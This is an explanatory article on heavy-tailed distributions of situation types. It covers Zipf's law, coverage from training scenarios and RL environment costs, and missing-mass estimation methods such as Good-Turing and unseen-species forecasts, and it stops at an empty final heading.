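# Heavy-tailed situations and the diminishing coverage gained from added training scenarios

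## What does it mean for situations to have a heavy tail?

In most jobs and on most journeys, a few kinds of situation come up constantly and a great many come up now and then. Situations have a heavy tail when the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of everything that happens. This matters when training a system on particular cases, because each further case adds less coverage than the one before.

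Requests to the IT help desk of the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, are a small example. ESM's *Request distribution* (2024) sorts 9,445 requests from 2023 into fifty named categories and a remainder called "Other". Checking suspicious emails was the most common, with 1,528 requests, or 16%. Installing approved software came fourth with 629, and password resets came sixteenth with 159. The fiftieth category, letting users connect from their laptops to their desktop machines, had seven.

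Each heading is a *situation type*, a class of circumstances that somebody has decided to count as the same case. Its *frequency* is the number of requests under it, or that number as a share of all requests. Its *rank* is its position when the types are listed from most to least common. A *training scenario* is a situation that somebody builds or records so that a system can learn from it. For example, if the ESM wanted to train a new employee or a program to work at the desk, someone might lock an account on a test machine and let the trainee work on it until the account opens.

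The ten most common types account for 6,025 requests, or 64% of the total. The 25 rarest named types, half of the list, account for 833, or 9%.

### Zipf's law

The best-known formula for lists of this shape bears the name of George Kingsley Zipf, an American linguist who studied word counts. In its simplest form the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. English comes fairly close. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American text, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The general form adds an exponent:

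$$p(r)=\frac{1/r^{s}}{1/1^{s}+1/2^{s}+\dots+1/N^{s}}$$

Here $p(r)$ is the probability that the next case belongs to the type of rank $r$, and $N$ is the number of types. The sum underneath only makes the probabilities add up to one. The *Zipf exponent* $s$ sets how fast frequency falls as rank increases. With $s=1$ the tenth type is a tenth as common as the first; with $s=1.5$ it is about a thirtieth as common, and with $s=0.8$ about a sixth. A smaller $s$ therefore leaves more of the cases to the rare types, and the tail is heavier. The formula gives these shares of all cases to the ten commonest types:

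| Zipf exponent | If there are 1,000 types | If there are 1,000,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 39% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 76% |

With $s=1.5$, the length of the list hardly affects the share of the top ten. Making the list a thousand times longer halves that share with $s=1$ and cuts it to about a fifth of its original value with $s=0.8$.

The number of types must be finite when $s$ is 1 or less, because the probability of the type ranked $k$ is $1/k^s$ divided by the sum of these terms over all types. For $s=1$ the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the terms from 1/5 to 1/8, those from 1/9 to 1/16, and so on. With infinitely many types, every type would have probability zero, which is not a valid distribution. For $s$ below 1 the terms after the first are larger, so the sum also grows without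 limit. When $s$ exceeds 1 the sum is finite (about 2.61 for $s=1.5$), so there can be infinitely many types. Anyone who claims an $s$ of 1 or less for road situations or office tasks therefore has to state the number of types as well, and the share of the top ten depends on that number.

With $s=1$ and fifty types, Zipf's law predicts that the top ten types account for 65.1% of cases. On the ESM's list, they account for 65.2% of the requests that have a named type. The agreement is partly luck, because the real list is flatter than Zipf's law at the top and much steeper at the bottom. The formula predicts about 2,050 requests for the first type and 41 for the fiftieth, but the desk logged 1,528 and 7.

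Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reviews a dozen quantities, from word counts to the sizes of cities, and observes that few of them follow a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, over their whole range. The exponent is also easy to measure wrongly. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5, fitted a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes, and got 2.26 with a claimed error of 0.02. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) adds that this kind of line-fitting doesn't show whether the data follow a power law at all. Zipf's law is therefore a convenient assumption for calculation, but any particular list may depart from it.

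Published exponents also need converting before they go into the formula above. Newman's exponent $\alpha$ describes how many types occur a given number of times, and a larger $\alpha$ corresponds to a smaller $s$. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the conversion. The rank of a type with frequency $f$ is the number of types at least that frequent, which is proportional to $f^{1-\alpha}$. Solving for $f$ gives $s=1/(\alpha-1)$. Newman's $\alpha$ of 2.20 for the words of *Moby Dick* thus becomes an $s$ of 0.83, and his 2.40 for visits to websites becomes 0.71. His 1.94 for American family names, which he fitted only to the most common ones, becomes 1.06, so $s$ can be above or below 1 in real data.

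### Long lists, heavy tails and rare disasters

People use "long tail" for three different things, and the confusion does some damage.

A long list of types does not necessarily have a heavy tail. If the frequencies of a million types follow Zipf's law with exponent $s=1.5$, the 999,000 types outside the most common thousand make up 2.3% of all cases, so a system that could not handle them would rarely fail because of them. With $s=1$ the same 999,000 types make up 48% of cases, and with $s=0.8$ they make up 79%.

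Whether a tail is heavy depends on those percentages. Statisticians have a stricter definition. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls a random quantity heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. He gives the example of a class of fifty students. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably rather tall, whereas if they have a million Instagram followers in total, one of them is probably a celebrity. The tail in this sense consists of the very large values, which on a frequency list belong to the most common types, so "tail" can refer to either end of the same list. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, counts word frequency as long-tailed because people use a few words, such as "the", extremely often, but "the" is at the head of a list ordered by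 rank.

The strict and looser meanings of "heavy tail" can both apply if the random quantity is the rank of the next case. For $s$ above 1, the probability that this rank exceeds $r$ falls roughly as $1/r^{s-1}$, which is slower than any exponential, so the strict definition applies. It can never apply to a finite list, since no case has a rank beyond the last. The looser meaning, that the rare types together make up a substantial share of the cases, is the useful one for situations.

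Some rare events do great harm. Hendrycks uses "tail event" for an event with a very low probability and a very high impact, and measures the risk as probability multiplied by severity. His examples include a bet that wins $15 with probability 99.9% and loses $10,000 with probability 0.1%. The player gains about $5 on average. If the chance of the loss rises to 0.3%, the player loses about $15 on average. In the original bet, a trainee who had practised only the winning outcome would have covered 99.9% of cases without encountering the $10,000 loss.

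Frequency and severity need separate rankings. Earthquakes and forest fires, for example, can be ranked by how often they occur or by how large they are, and *Rank Distributions* (2017) shows that the two rankings generally follow different curves. *What's hard about long tails*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a heavy tail in each. A fire insurer's expected losses come almost entirely from a few gigantic fires, while the failures of self-driving cars are unrelated to one another and each does limited damage. A comment under the essay describes the difficulty with self-driving cars as "the aggregate frequency of individually rare events", which is a heavy tail of frequencies and would exist even if every failure were equally bad.

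Research on driving often doesn't separate rarity from difficulty and danger. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), which trains driving systems on simulated hard cases, describes long-tail scenarios as infrequent, highly diverse and a potential source of serious safety problems. *nuReasoning* (2026) rates how "long-tail" the scenes in its dataset are by difficulty and danger, with 1 to 2 for normal driving and 7 to 8 for strong braking, evasive lane changes or hidden hazards. The paper warns that its selection does not reflect how often such events occur in routine driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) includes night-time scenes in its long-tail collection alongside accidents and road closures, although night driving is not rare. These collections may be very good tests of driving, but they don't show how often such situations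 occur.

### Coverage of cases and coverage of types

*Coverage* is the share of cases met in use whose situation type already has a training scenario. It equals the sum of $p(r)$ over those types. The rest is the *uncovered share*, which statisticians call the missing mass when the scenarios come from a sample of records.

The share of types covered can differ greatly from the share of cases covered. With a million types and $s=1$, the ten most common types are 0.001% of the types but account for 20% of the cases. Scenarios for the 900,000 rarest types would cover 90% of the types but only 16% of the cases, less than the ten most common types alone.

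Newman's family names show the same gap in real data. He cites estimates that Americans have about 1.5 million different family names, and that about 75% of the population have one of the 15,000 most common. A clerk who learned to spell those would know 1% of the names but would be right for about three in four people. The remaining quarter of the population have names spread across nearly 1.5 million others.

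Coverage in this sense weighs every case equally, whether a mistake would waste a minute or kill someone. It also measures only whether a scenario of the right type exists. It does not measure whether the system learned anything from that scenario, or *generalisation*, the correct handling of types that were not among the scenarios.

### Grain

All of these numbers depend on *grain*, which is how finely someone has sorted the situations into types. The ESM's list shows how much grain matters.

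Twenty-nine of the fifty named rows, with 6,312 requests in total, fit fairly clearly into four broad groups. Twelve rows concern a person's account or access rights (2,294 requests), four concern software (1,318), eleven concern equipment (1,085), and two are security alerts (1,615). Suppose a training set has one scenario for each group: resetting a password, uninstalling a program, replacing a toner cartridge, and tracing an alert to a network socket. These four scenarios cover all 6,312 requests if each broad group counts as one type, but only 428 of them (7%) if each of the ESM's own rows does.

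Neither way of sorting is obviously right. The coarse one implies that a trainee who can reset a password can also register an external user, which is doubtful. The ESM's rows have problems too. "Access and permissions" and "Access Rights" are separate entries, and the second-largest row is "Other Request", with 1,036 unspecified cases. If that row and the other catch-all in the top ten are replaced by the next two rows, the top ten's share drops from 64% to 53%. Finer sorting would lower it further, since the 502 requests for new software could be one type or as many types as there are programs. If the sorting were so fine that no two requests counted as the same type, coverage would be zero no matter how many scenarios anyone built.

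A sensible way to divide situations into types puts two in the same type when a system that has learned to handle one will also handle the other. This depends on the system as well as the situations, so a coverage figure means very little without a statement of how finely the situations were divided.

### Why the question arises

Ordinary driving supplies many examples of common situations and hardly any of rare ones. When the robotaxi company Waymo searched its driving data for the dataset described in *WOD-E2E* (2025), only 0.03% passed human review as long-tail. Developers of general AI models face the question of coverage when they buy training scenarios. They train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The attempts take place in *environments* (training scenarios with their scoring rules), some of which come from outside firms.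 Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in that business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

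## How much does each added scenario cover when the frequencies are known?

Whether a scenario is worth $200 or $2,000 depends on how much coverage it adds. The simplest calculation assumes that the builder knows how often every situation type occurs, builds one scenario per type starting with the most common, and has a system that learns from each scenario to handle only that type. Nobody has a complete list of these frequencies for roads or offices, and a builder who works from a sample of records will get less coverage from the same number of scenarios. The figures below are therefore upper limits for scenarios that don't generalise.

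### Building the commonest types first

Designers of internet caches have the same problem. A cache is a small, fast store that holds copies of some of the items people request, such as web pages or videos, and its hit rate is the share of requests that it can serve. If situation types take the place of items and scenarios take the place of stored copies, the hit rate is coverage. As Paschos, Iosifidis and Caire (2019) show in *Cache Optimization Models and Algorithms*, a cache with room for $K$ items does best with the $K$ most popular ones, because swapping any of them for a less popular item would lower the hit rate. Under Zipf's law the coverage of the $K$ commonest types is therefore

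$$C(K)=\frac{H(K,s)}{H(N,s)},\qquad H(K,s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\dots+\frac{1}{K^s}$$

The $K$-th scenario adds $p(K)=1/(K^s\,H(N,s))$ to coverage. With $s=1$ and a million types, $H(N,s)$ is 14.39. The first scenario then adds 6.9 percentage points, the hundredth adds 0.07, and the ten-thousandth adds 0.0007.

The sum $H(K,s)$ is close to the area under the curve $1/x^s$ between 1 and $K$, and how that area grows with $K$ depends on whether $s$ is below or above 1.

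At $s=1$ the area is $\ln K$, and the sum is very nearly $\ln K+0.577$. Multiplying $K$ by ten therefore adds about 2.303 to the sum, whatever the starting value of $K$. Dividing by the full sum of 14.39 gives a gain of 16 percentage points of coverage for each tenfold increase in the number of scenarios.

For $s$ below 1, the sum is roughly $K^{1-s}/(1-s)$ when $K$ is large. Coverage is the ratio of two such sums, so the factor $1-s$ cancels and coverage is roughly $(K/N)^{1-s}$, where $K/N$ is the fraction of the list that the builder has completed. At $s=0.8$, ten times as many scenarios multiply coverage by about 1.6.

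For $s$ above 1, the full sum is finite even with unlimited types, so it is easier to work with the part left uncovered after $K$ scenarios. The area under the curve beyond $K$ approximates that part and equals $K^{-(s-1)}/(s-1)$, so the uncovered share shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^{-(s-1)}$. At $s=1.5$, ten times as many scenarios cut the uncovered share to about a third.

Exact sums give these figures:

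| Zipf exponent | Number of types | 100 scenarios | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Scenarios needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unlimited | 92% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 59 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 36% | 52% | 68% | 84% | about 237,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,000,000 | 11% | 21% | 36% | 61% | about 609,000 |

The approximation for $s$ below 1 is fairly inaccurate when $K$ is small. For 100 scenarios at $s=0.8$, it gives 16%, but the true figure is 11%. Paschos and colleagues note that the error of such approximations is worst near $s=1$ and shrinks as the numbers grow.

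When $s$ is below 1, the length of the list matters a great deal, as it does for the share of the ten most common types, and a short list with a heavy tail can be covered with fairly few scenarios. *Impact of traffic mix on caching performance in a content-centric network* (Fricker, Robert and colleagues, 2012) compared catalogues of 10,000 and 100 million items. For lists of those two lengths, 1,000 scenarios would cover 90% and 79% of cases at $s=1.2$, but 57% and 8% at $s=0.8$. The paper's model of internet traffic assumed an exponent of 0.8 both for films on demand and for videos that users upload. One terabyte of storage was enough for a high hit rate on the films, whose whole catalogue took up about a terabyte, while the uploaded videos needed about a hundred terabytes.

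The exponent has to be measured, and the caching literature has many measurements. Paschos and colleagues list 25 for web pages, videos, photos and shared files. Fourteen lie wholly below 1 and four wholly above it, with extremes of 0.5 and 1.87. Requests for web pages are not road situations, so these measurements are only a reason to take the lower rows of the table seriously.

In *Finite Cache, Infinite Request Stream*, Cao and colleagues (1998) compared the formula with request logs from two universities and a computer company. Hit rates rose in proportion to the logarithm of the cache size, as the formula predicts when $s$ is close to 1. But the predicted hit rates were much higher than the real ones, partly because pages change after a cache has stored them.

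### When to stop building

Let $V$ be the value of full coverage, meaning what the builder would gain from a system that handled every case instead of none, and let $c$ be the cost of one scenario. The $K$-th scenario brings in $p(K)\,V$, so it is worth building only if

$$p(K)\,V>c$$

Since $p(K)$ falls as $K$ rises, once one scenario fails this test, all later ones fail it too. Solving for $K$ gives a stopping point of about $(V/(c\,H(N,s)))^{1/s}$.

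Suppose $s=1$, there are a million types, full coverage is worth $100 million, and each scenario costs $10,000. The 694th scenario adds $10,011 of value and the 695th adds $9,997, so the builder stops at 694. Coverage is then 49%, and covering any of the remaining cases would cost more than it is worth. If full coverage were worth $200 million, the builder would build about twice as many scenarios and gain 4.8 percentage points of coverage.

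By the same calculation, a scenario is worth at most about $695,000 for the tenth most common type, $69,500 for the hundredth, $6,950 for the thousandth, $695 for the ten-thousandth and $69 for the hundred-thousandth.

With $s=1$, total spending doesn't depend on the price $c$ of a scenario, as long as the builder doesn't run out of types. The builder buys $V/(c\,H)$ scenarios, so total spending is $V/H$, which is $6.9 million here. If scenarios become ten times cheaper, the builder buys ten times as many. A lower price leads the builder to spend more when $s=0.8$ and less when $s=1.5$.

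### What scenarios cost in practice

The $10,000 in that example is invented. Published prices exist for reinforcement-learning environments, but they need sorting because firms often use "environment" for a piece of simulated software and "task" for one job inside it, with its grader. A training scenario costs the price of a task plus its share of the software's price.

The best available figure for the price of a task is the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain collected. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task costs $20,000. Expert labour explains part of these prices. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and at that rate $2,000 buys five hours.

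Simulated software costs more. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put a website replica at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. In the newsletter post *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg cites prices of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of the business programs Linear and Salesforce. Companies' real records are also sold. The start-up Micro1 says it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for one mid-sized company's data and turns some of it into simulated workplaces, according to Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider.

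A $300,000 replica can meet the stopping rule because it can support hundreds of tasks. If it served only one situation type, that type would have to be among the 23 most common. With 300 tasks at $1,000 each, one for each type, the replica and tasks together cost $600,000, which pays for itself if the 300 types together make up 0.6% of cases. The tenth most common type alone makes up 0.7%.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports the same premium, saying American developers pay it to keep competitors from buying the same product. If the ordinary range is for non-exclusive sales, an exclusive task at the top of that range costs $8,000 to $10,000, so the invented price was not absurd.

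Here is the example again at published prices, still with $100 million for full coverage:

| Cost per scenario | $s=1.5$, unlimited types | $s=1$, a million types | $s=0.8$, a million types |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3,320 scenarios, 99% | 34,700 scenarios, 77% | 60,400 scenarios, 55% |
| $2,000 | 715 scenarios, 97% | 3,470 scenarios, 61% | 3,400 scenarios, 28% |
| $10,000 | 244 scenarios, 95% | 694 scenarios, 49% | 454 scenarios, 17% |
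| $20,000 | 154 scenarios, 94% | 347 scenarios, 45% | 191 scenarios, 13% |

Coverage depends more on the exponent than on the price. A hundredfold difference in price changes coverage by 5 points at $s=1.5$, while at any one price, coverage differs by at least 44 points between $s=1.5$ and $s=0.8$.

The purchase price of a scenario leaves out the computing needed to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this at $2,400 a task. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run, and five runs over the task's life. The estimate may be too high, because their company, Mechanize, sells high-priced tasks, and $15 was the retail price for using a model, which is probably more than the computing costs a developer. But even a third of their estimate would be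 four times the price of a $200 task.

Adding the full $2,400 raises the price range from $200–$2,000 to $2,600–$4,400. At $s=1$, the builder then stops at 2,670 scenarios with 59% coverage at the lowest price, and at 1,580 scenarios with 55% coverage at the highest. The difference in coverage between the two ends of the range falls from 16 percentage points to 4.

Erdil and colleagues argue that the cost of computing justifies buying more expensive tasks. Under the stopping rule, whether they are right depends on how often the cheaper tasks succeed. Suppose a $200 task teaches its type half the time and a $2,000 task always does. Ignoring computing, the cheap tasks cost $400 per type learned and are the better buy. With $2,400 of computing per task, they cost $5,200 per type learned, against $4,400 for the expensive ones. Erdil and colleagues don't measure that success rate. In August 2025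 they predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain, who cite their estimate of computing costs, still found most prices below that.

Some scenarios cost much less than these. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub, discards those without usable tests, and ends with 21,336 tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Because costs differ widely between types, a builder should rank the types by probability per dollar instead of by probability. In the example with $s=1$, a type of rank 5,000 that costs $50 is a good purchase because covering it is worth $1,390, but a type of rank 1,000 that costs $10,000 isn't, because covering it is worth $6,950. Ranking this way favours software,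 where existing tests can do the grading, over jobs where someone has to write the grader.

The total budgets are much less certain than the prices. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), estimated Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. With $s=1$ and a million types, the right budget is 6.9% of the value of full coverage, so a budget of $1 billion would make sense for a buyer who valued full coverage at $14 billion, and $50 million for one who valued it at $720 million.

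### How the assumptions affect the answer

Raising the value of full coverage increases the coverage worth paying for, but slowly. If full coverage is worth $10 billion and each scenario costs $2,000, a builder facing $s=1$ would stop at 347,000 scenarios, with 93% coverage. With $s=0.8$, the same builder would cover all million types, at a cost of $2 billion. On a finite list, a heavier tail makes the rarest types more frequent, which raises the value of the last scenarios and lowers that of the first. Here the last scenario is worth $2,119, slightly more than it costs.

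All of these builders start with a system that can't do anything. A current AI model already handles many common tasks, and scenarios for those would add no coverage. Suppose it handles the thousand most common types, which gives it 52% coverage at $s=1$. If full coverage is again worth $100 million, no further scenario is worth building at $10,000. At $2,000 each, it is worth building 2,470 more, which adds 8.6 points of coverage for $4.9 million. Each scenario costs the same as it would for a builder starting from nothing, but the remaining types are all fairly rare.

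The system may also fail to learn a type from its scenario. In reinforcement learning the system learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the system cannot handle a rare type at all, the builder may have to supply easier versions first, and that type then takes several scenarios.

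Of these assumptions, equal value for every case fits driving worst. At $s=1$, covering a type of rank 100,000 is worth $69 if its cases matter as much as the average case, but it would justify a scenario costing $10,000 if a failure in that type did 144 times the average damage. A builder who cares about severity should therefore rank types by probability multiplied by the cost of failure.

Frequencies also change. Suppose the $100 million arrives evenly over five years, and the situations change so much that each scenario is useless after a year. Each year's scenarios can then capture at most $20 million of value, so the builder makes 138 a year and covers 38% of cases. If scenarios lasted all five years, the builder would make 694, about the same total number, and cover 49%. Evidence on how long environments last is mixed. Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as a single purchase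 that developers reuse for later models, while ChinaTalk reports that an environment loses value as models improve, which is why vendors hurry to sell it to as many customers as possible.

The assumption that a model learns only one type from each scenario could matter more than all the prices. If it learned ten types of similar rank from each scenario, the cost per type would fall to a tenth, and the builder in the original example would reach 65% coverage instead of 49% with the same $6.9 million. Experiments are needed to find out how far real training achieves this.

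Finally, the calculation requires an accurate frequency curve. *Exploring the Memory-Bandwidth Tradeoff in an Information-Centric Network* (2013) describes a measured popularity curve whose head, middle and tail each follow a different law. Treating the whole curve as a Zipf law with exponent 0.8 gave inaccurate hit rates for small caches, which depend on the head, and for large ones, which depend on the tail.

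Even when Zipf's law holds exactly, an exponent fitted to records can be misleading. Paschos and colleagues generated 1.46 million requests for 566,000 items from a Zipf law with exponent 0.6082. They ranked the items by how often each appeared in the sample, as anyone with only the records would have to, and the fitted exponent was 0.6406. That difference of about 5% makes a thousand scenarios appear to cover 9.6% of cases when they really cover 7.9%. The error came from the rare items, whose order in a sample depends largely on chance. A fit to only the thousand most common items gave a much closer 0.6050.

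## How much is missing when nobody has a full list of situations?

A builder without a list of situation types has to find them in records, such as help-desk tickets or driving logs. The simplest plan is to collect $n$ cases and build one scenario for every type that appears. The uncovered share is the missing mass, the total probability of the types that haven't appeared yet.

Suppose that each case is an independent draw from the same distribution. A type with probability $p$ is absent from one case with probability $1-p$, and from all $n$ cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. A type that makes up one case in a thousand is absent from 1,000 records 37% of the time and from 3,000 records 5% of the time. Each absent type adds its own probability to the missing mass, so the expected missing mass is

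$$E[M_n]=\sum_r p(r)\,\bigl(1-p(r)\bigr)^n$$

### How fast the missing mass shrinks

A rough argument shows how fast the number of distinct types grows under Zipf's law with $s$ above 1 and unlimited types. A type much more common than one in $n$ has almost certainly appeared, and a type much rarer than that almost certainly hasn't. The boundary is near the rank $r^*$ whose probability is $1/n$. Since $p(r)$ is proportional to $1/r^s$, this rank is proportional to $n^{1/s}$, and so is the number of distinct types in the records. The vocabulary of a text grows with its length in the same way, which linguists call Heaps' law.

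The types beyond rank $r^*$ make up a share of cases roughly proportional to $(r^*)^{-(s-1)}$. Putting $n^{1/s}$ in place of $r^*$ shows that the missing mass falls as

$$n^{-(1-1/s)}$$

For $s=1.5$ the power is one third. Ten times as many records therefore cut the missing mass by a factor of only 2.2, and halving it takes eight times as many records. With $s=1$ and a million types, each tenfold increase in records removes about 16 percentage points until most of the types have appeared. Evaluating the sums gives these averages:

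| Records | Types seen, $s=1.5$, unlimited types | Missing mass | Types seen, $s=1$, a million types | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 | 9.4% | 694 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 655 | 4.4% | 5,346 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 3,042 | 2.0% | 37,500 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 14,100 | 0.9% | 217,000 | 15% |

Even at $s=1.5$, the builder needs about 835,000 records to bring the missing mass down to 1%, and about 835 million to reach 0.1%.

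Working from records also wastes some scenarios on less common types that happened to turn up. The 655 types in the second row leave 4.4% of cases uncovered, whereas the 655 most common types would leave 3.0%. At $s=1$, the 5,346 types found in the records leave 47% uncovered, whereas the 5,346 most common would leave 36%.

The rigorous version of this argument goes back to a 1967 paper by Samuel Karlin about balls thrown into infinitely many boxes, where the boxes are types and the balls are cases. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys and extends his results. The frequencies need to follow Zipf's law only among the rare types, and even there they may depart from it by a factor that changes very slowly with rank, such as a logarithm. The growth rates then hold for the actual counts in one long set of records as well as for averages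 over many. The fraction of observed types that have appeared exactly once also approaches $1/s$, which is two thirds at $s=1.5$.

### The Good-Turing estimate

All of these figures require the probabilities, which the builder doesn't have. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, requires only the records. It divides the number of types seen exactly once (singletons) by the number of cases. If 10,000 cases contain 600 singletons, about 6% of new cases will belong to types that the records don't contain.

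The estimate works because each record can be removed and treated as a new case. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 records exactly when it is a singleton, so repeating this for every record gives a missing type in 600 of 10,000 trials. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) describes the estimate this way and gives the algebra. A type with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ cases with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, the expected missing mass after $n-1$ cases.

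The Good-Turing estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case risk, the expected squared error under the least favourable distribution, between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$. For 10,000 cases, that means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. No method can get its worst-case risk below 0.25/$n$, or an error of 0.5 points, so a better method could reduce the worst-case error by at most about 0.3 points. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* gives a confidence interval for the actual missing mass, which varies from one set of records to the next.

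Like coverage itself, the estimate depends on how finely situations are divided into types. The ESM's help-desk list has no singletons, so the estimate is zero, but whoever made the list put the rare requests into "Other". If every case were its own type, the estimate would be 100%. Mislabeled cases can also raise the estimate. If 100 of 10,000 tickets each have a mistyped label that occurs nowhere else, these false singletons add one percentage point.

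The assumption of independent cases is also doubtful. A single phishing campaign can bring a hundred people to the help desk on one morning with the same email, and consecutive minutes of a drive resemble each other. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) discusses the same problem for naturalists, who tend to find butterflies of one species together. He treats each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as an independent draw and adapts several methods for predicting new species to that unit. A builder could likewise treat each day's tickets or each whole drive as one draw.

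His approach needs a limit on how many types one draw can contain. If all the animals lived in a single cave, an expedition would discover either all of them or none, and nobody could predict the discovery from earlier expeditions. Similarly, a new tax law or a change of software could introduce many situation types to an office at once.

### What zero occurrences can prove

Suppose a builder is worried about one particular situation that hasn't occurred in $n$ cases. If its probability is $p$, the chance of not seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So the builder can be 95% confident that the probability is at most about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. For 10,000 cases the limit is 0.03%, or about one case in 3,300.

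Situations that haven't occurred in 10,000 cases can't be ignored, because the rule limits the probability of only one type and there may be a great many types. Suppose that half of all cases belong to 100,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in 200,000, which is one-sixtieth of the 0.03% limit. After 10,000 records, each rare type still has a 95% chance of being absent, and the missing mass is 48%. Adding up the individual limits gives no useful limit on the total, since 100,000 times 0.03% is 3,000%.

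The builder also cannot treat "everything not yet seen" as a single type and apply the rule to it, because the rule assumes that someone chose the type before looking at the records. The unseen types are by definition those that do not occur in the records, so their absence is no evidence that they are rare as a group.

The rule does work for the whole uncovered share if the builder fixes the list of scenarios before collecting fresh cases. If 3,000 fresh cases all belong to types on the list, the uncovered share is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is an easy way to check a list that someone believes to be complete, such as a catalogue of road scenarios. With $s=1.5$, a list built from a million records would probably fail, because about 0.9% of fresh cases, or about 28 in 3,000, would belong to types not on the list.

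### Predicting new types further ahead

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet recorded. But someone who releases a system wants to know how many new types it will meet over its whole period of use, which may include far more cases than the records do.

Biologists have studied this question since the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 species twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer in the form that I. J. Good and George Toulmin worked out in 1956:

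$$118-74+44-24+\dots-12+6=75$$

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose that a species should turn up $\lambda$ times on average in two years. The chance that it is absent from the first two years and present in the next two is

$$e^{-\lambda}\,(1-e^{-\lambda})=e^{-\lambda}\lambda-e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!}+e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!}-\dots$$

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times in the first two years. Corbet's table shows how many species were caught each number of times, so these counts can stand in for the unknown probabilities.

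For a second period $t$ times as long as the first, the $i$-th term is multiplied by $t^i$. This is harmless while $t$ is at most 1. But if Corbet had planned six more years, so that $t=3$, the six species that he caught fifteen times would add $6\times3^{15}$, or 86 million species, to the sum. Orlitsky and colleagues shrink the later terms to prevent this. They prove that with $n$ records the result is reliable for periods up to about $\log n$ times as long as the first, and that no method can do substantially better for every possible distribution. Going from 10,000 records to a million would therefore lengthen the period that can be predicted reliably by only about half.

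This is far too short for many uses. A firm with 10,000 old tickets might want a system that handles ten million new ones, which is a thousand times as many. Forecasting that far takes an assumption about the shape of the tail, and the usual one is a power law. Eriksson estimates the power $1/s$ as the number of singletons divided by the number of types seen. If the records contain $S$ types and the new cases are $r$ times as many as the old, he predicts

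$$S\,\bigl((1+r)^{1/s}-1\bigr)$$

new types. With 10,000 records, 655 types and 437 singletons, which is what Zipf's law with $s=1.5$ gives on average, the estimated power is 0.667. The forecast for another 90,000 cases is about 2,390 new types, and the true average is 2,387.

The forecast is good because the assumption is true. Suppose instead that 300 equally common types make up 95% of cases, and 500,000 equally rare types share the other 5%. Ten thousand records then contain all 300 common types many times over, and about 500 cases of rare types, usually all different. The records would look the same if 500 million rare types shared that 5%. The Good-Turing estimate is correctly 5% in both examples. But Eriksson's formula forecasts that about 250,000 types will have appeared after 100 million records, when the actual totals would be about 500,000 in the first example and almost 5 million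 in the second. By then the missing mass is practically zero in the first and still almost 5% in the second. Singletons can be used to estimate the total probability of the unseen types, but not how many types share it, and the amount of data needed to cover them depends on that number.

### Can records show that the tail follows a power law?

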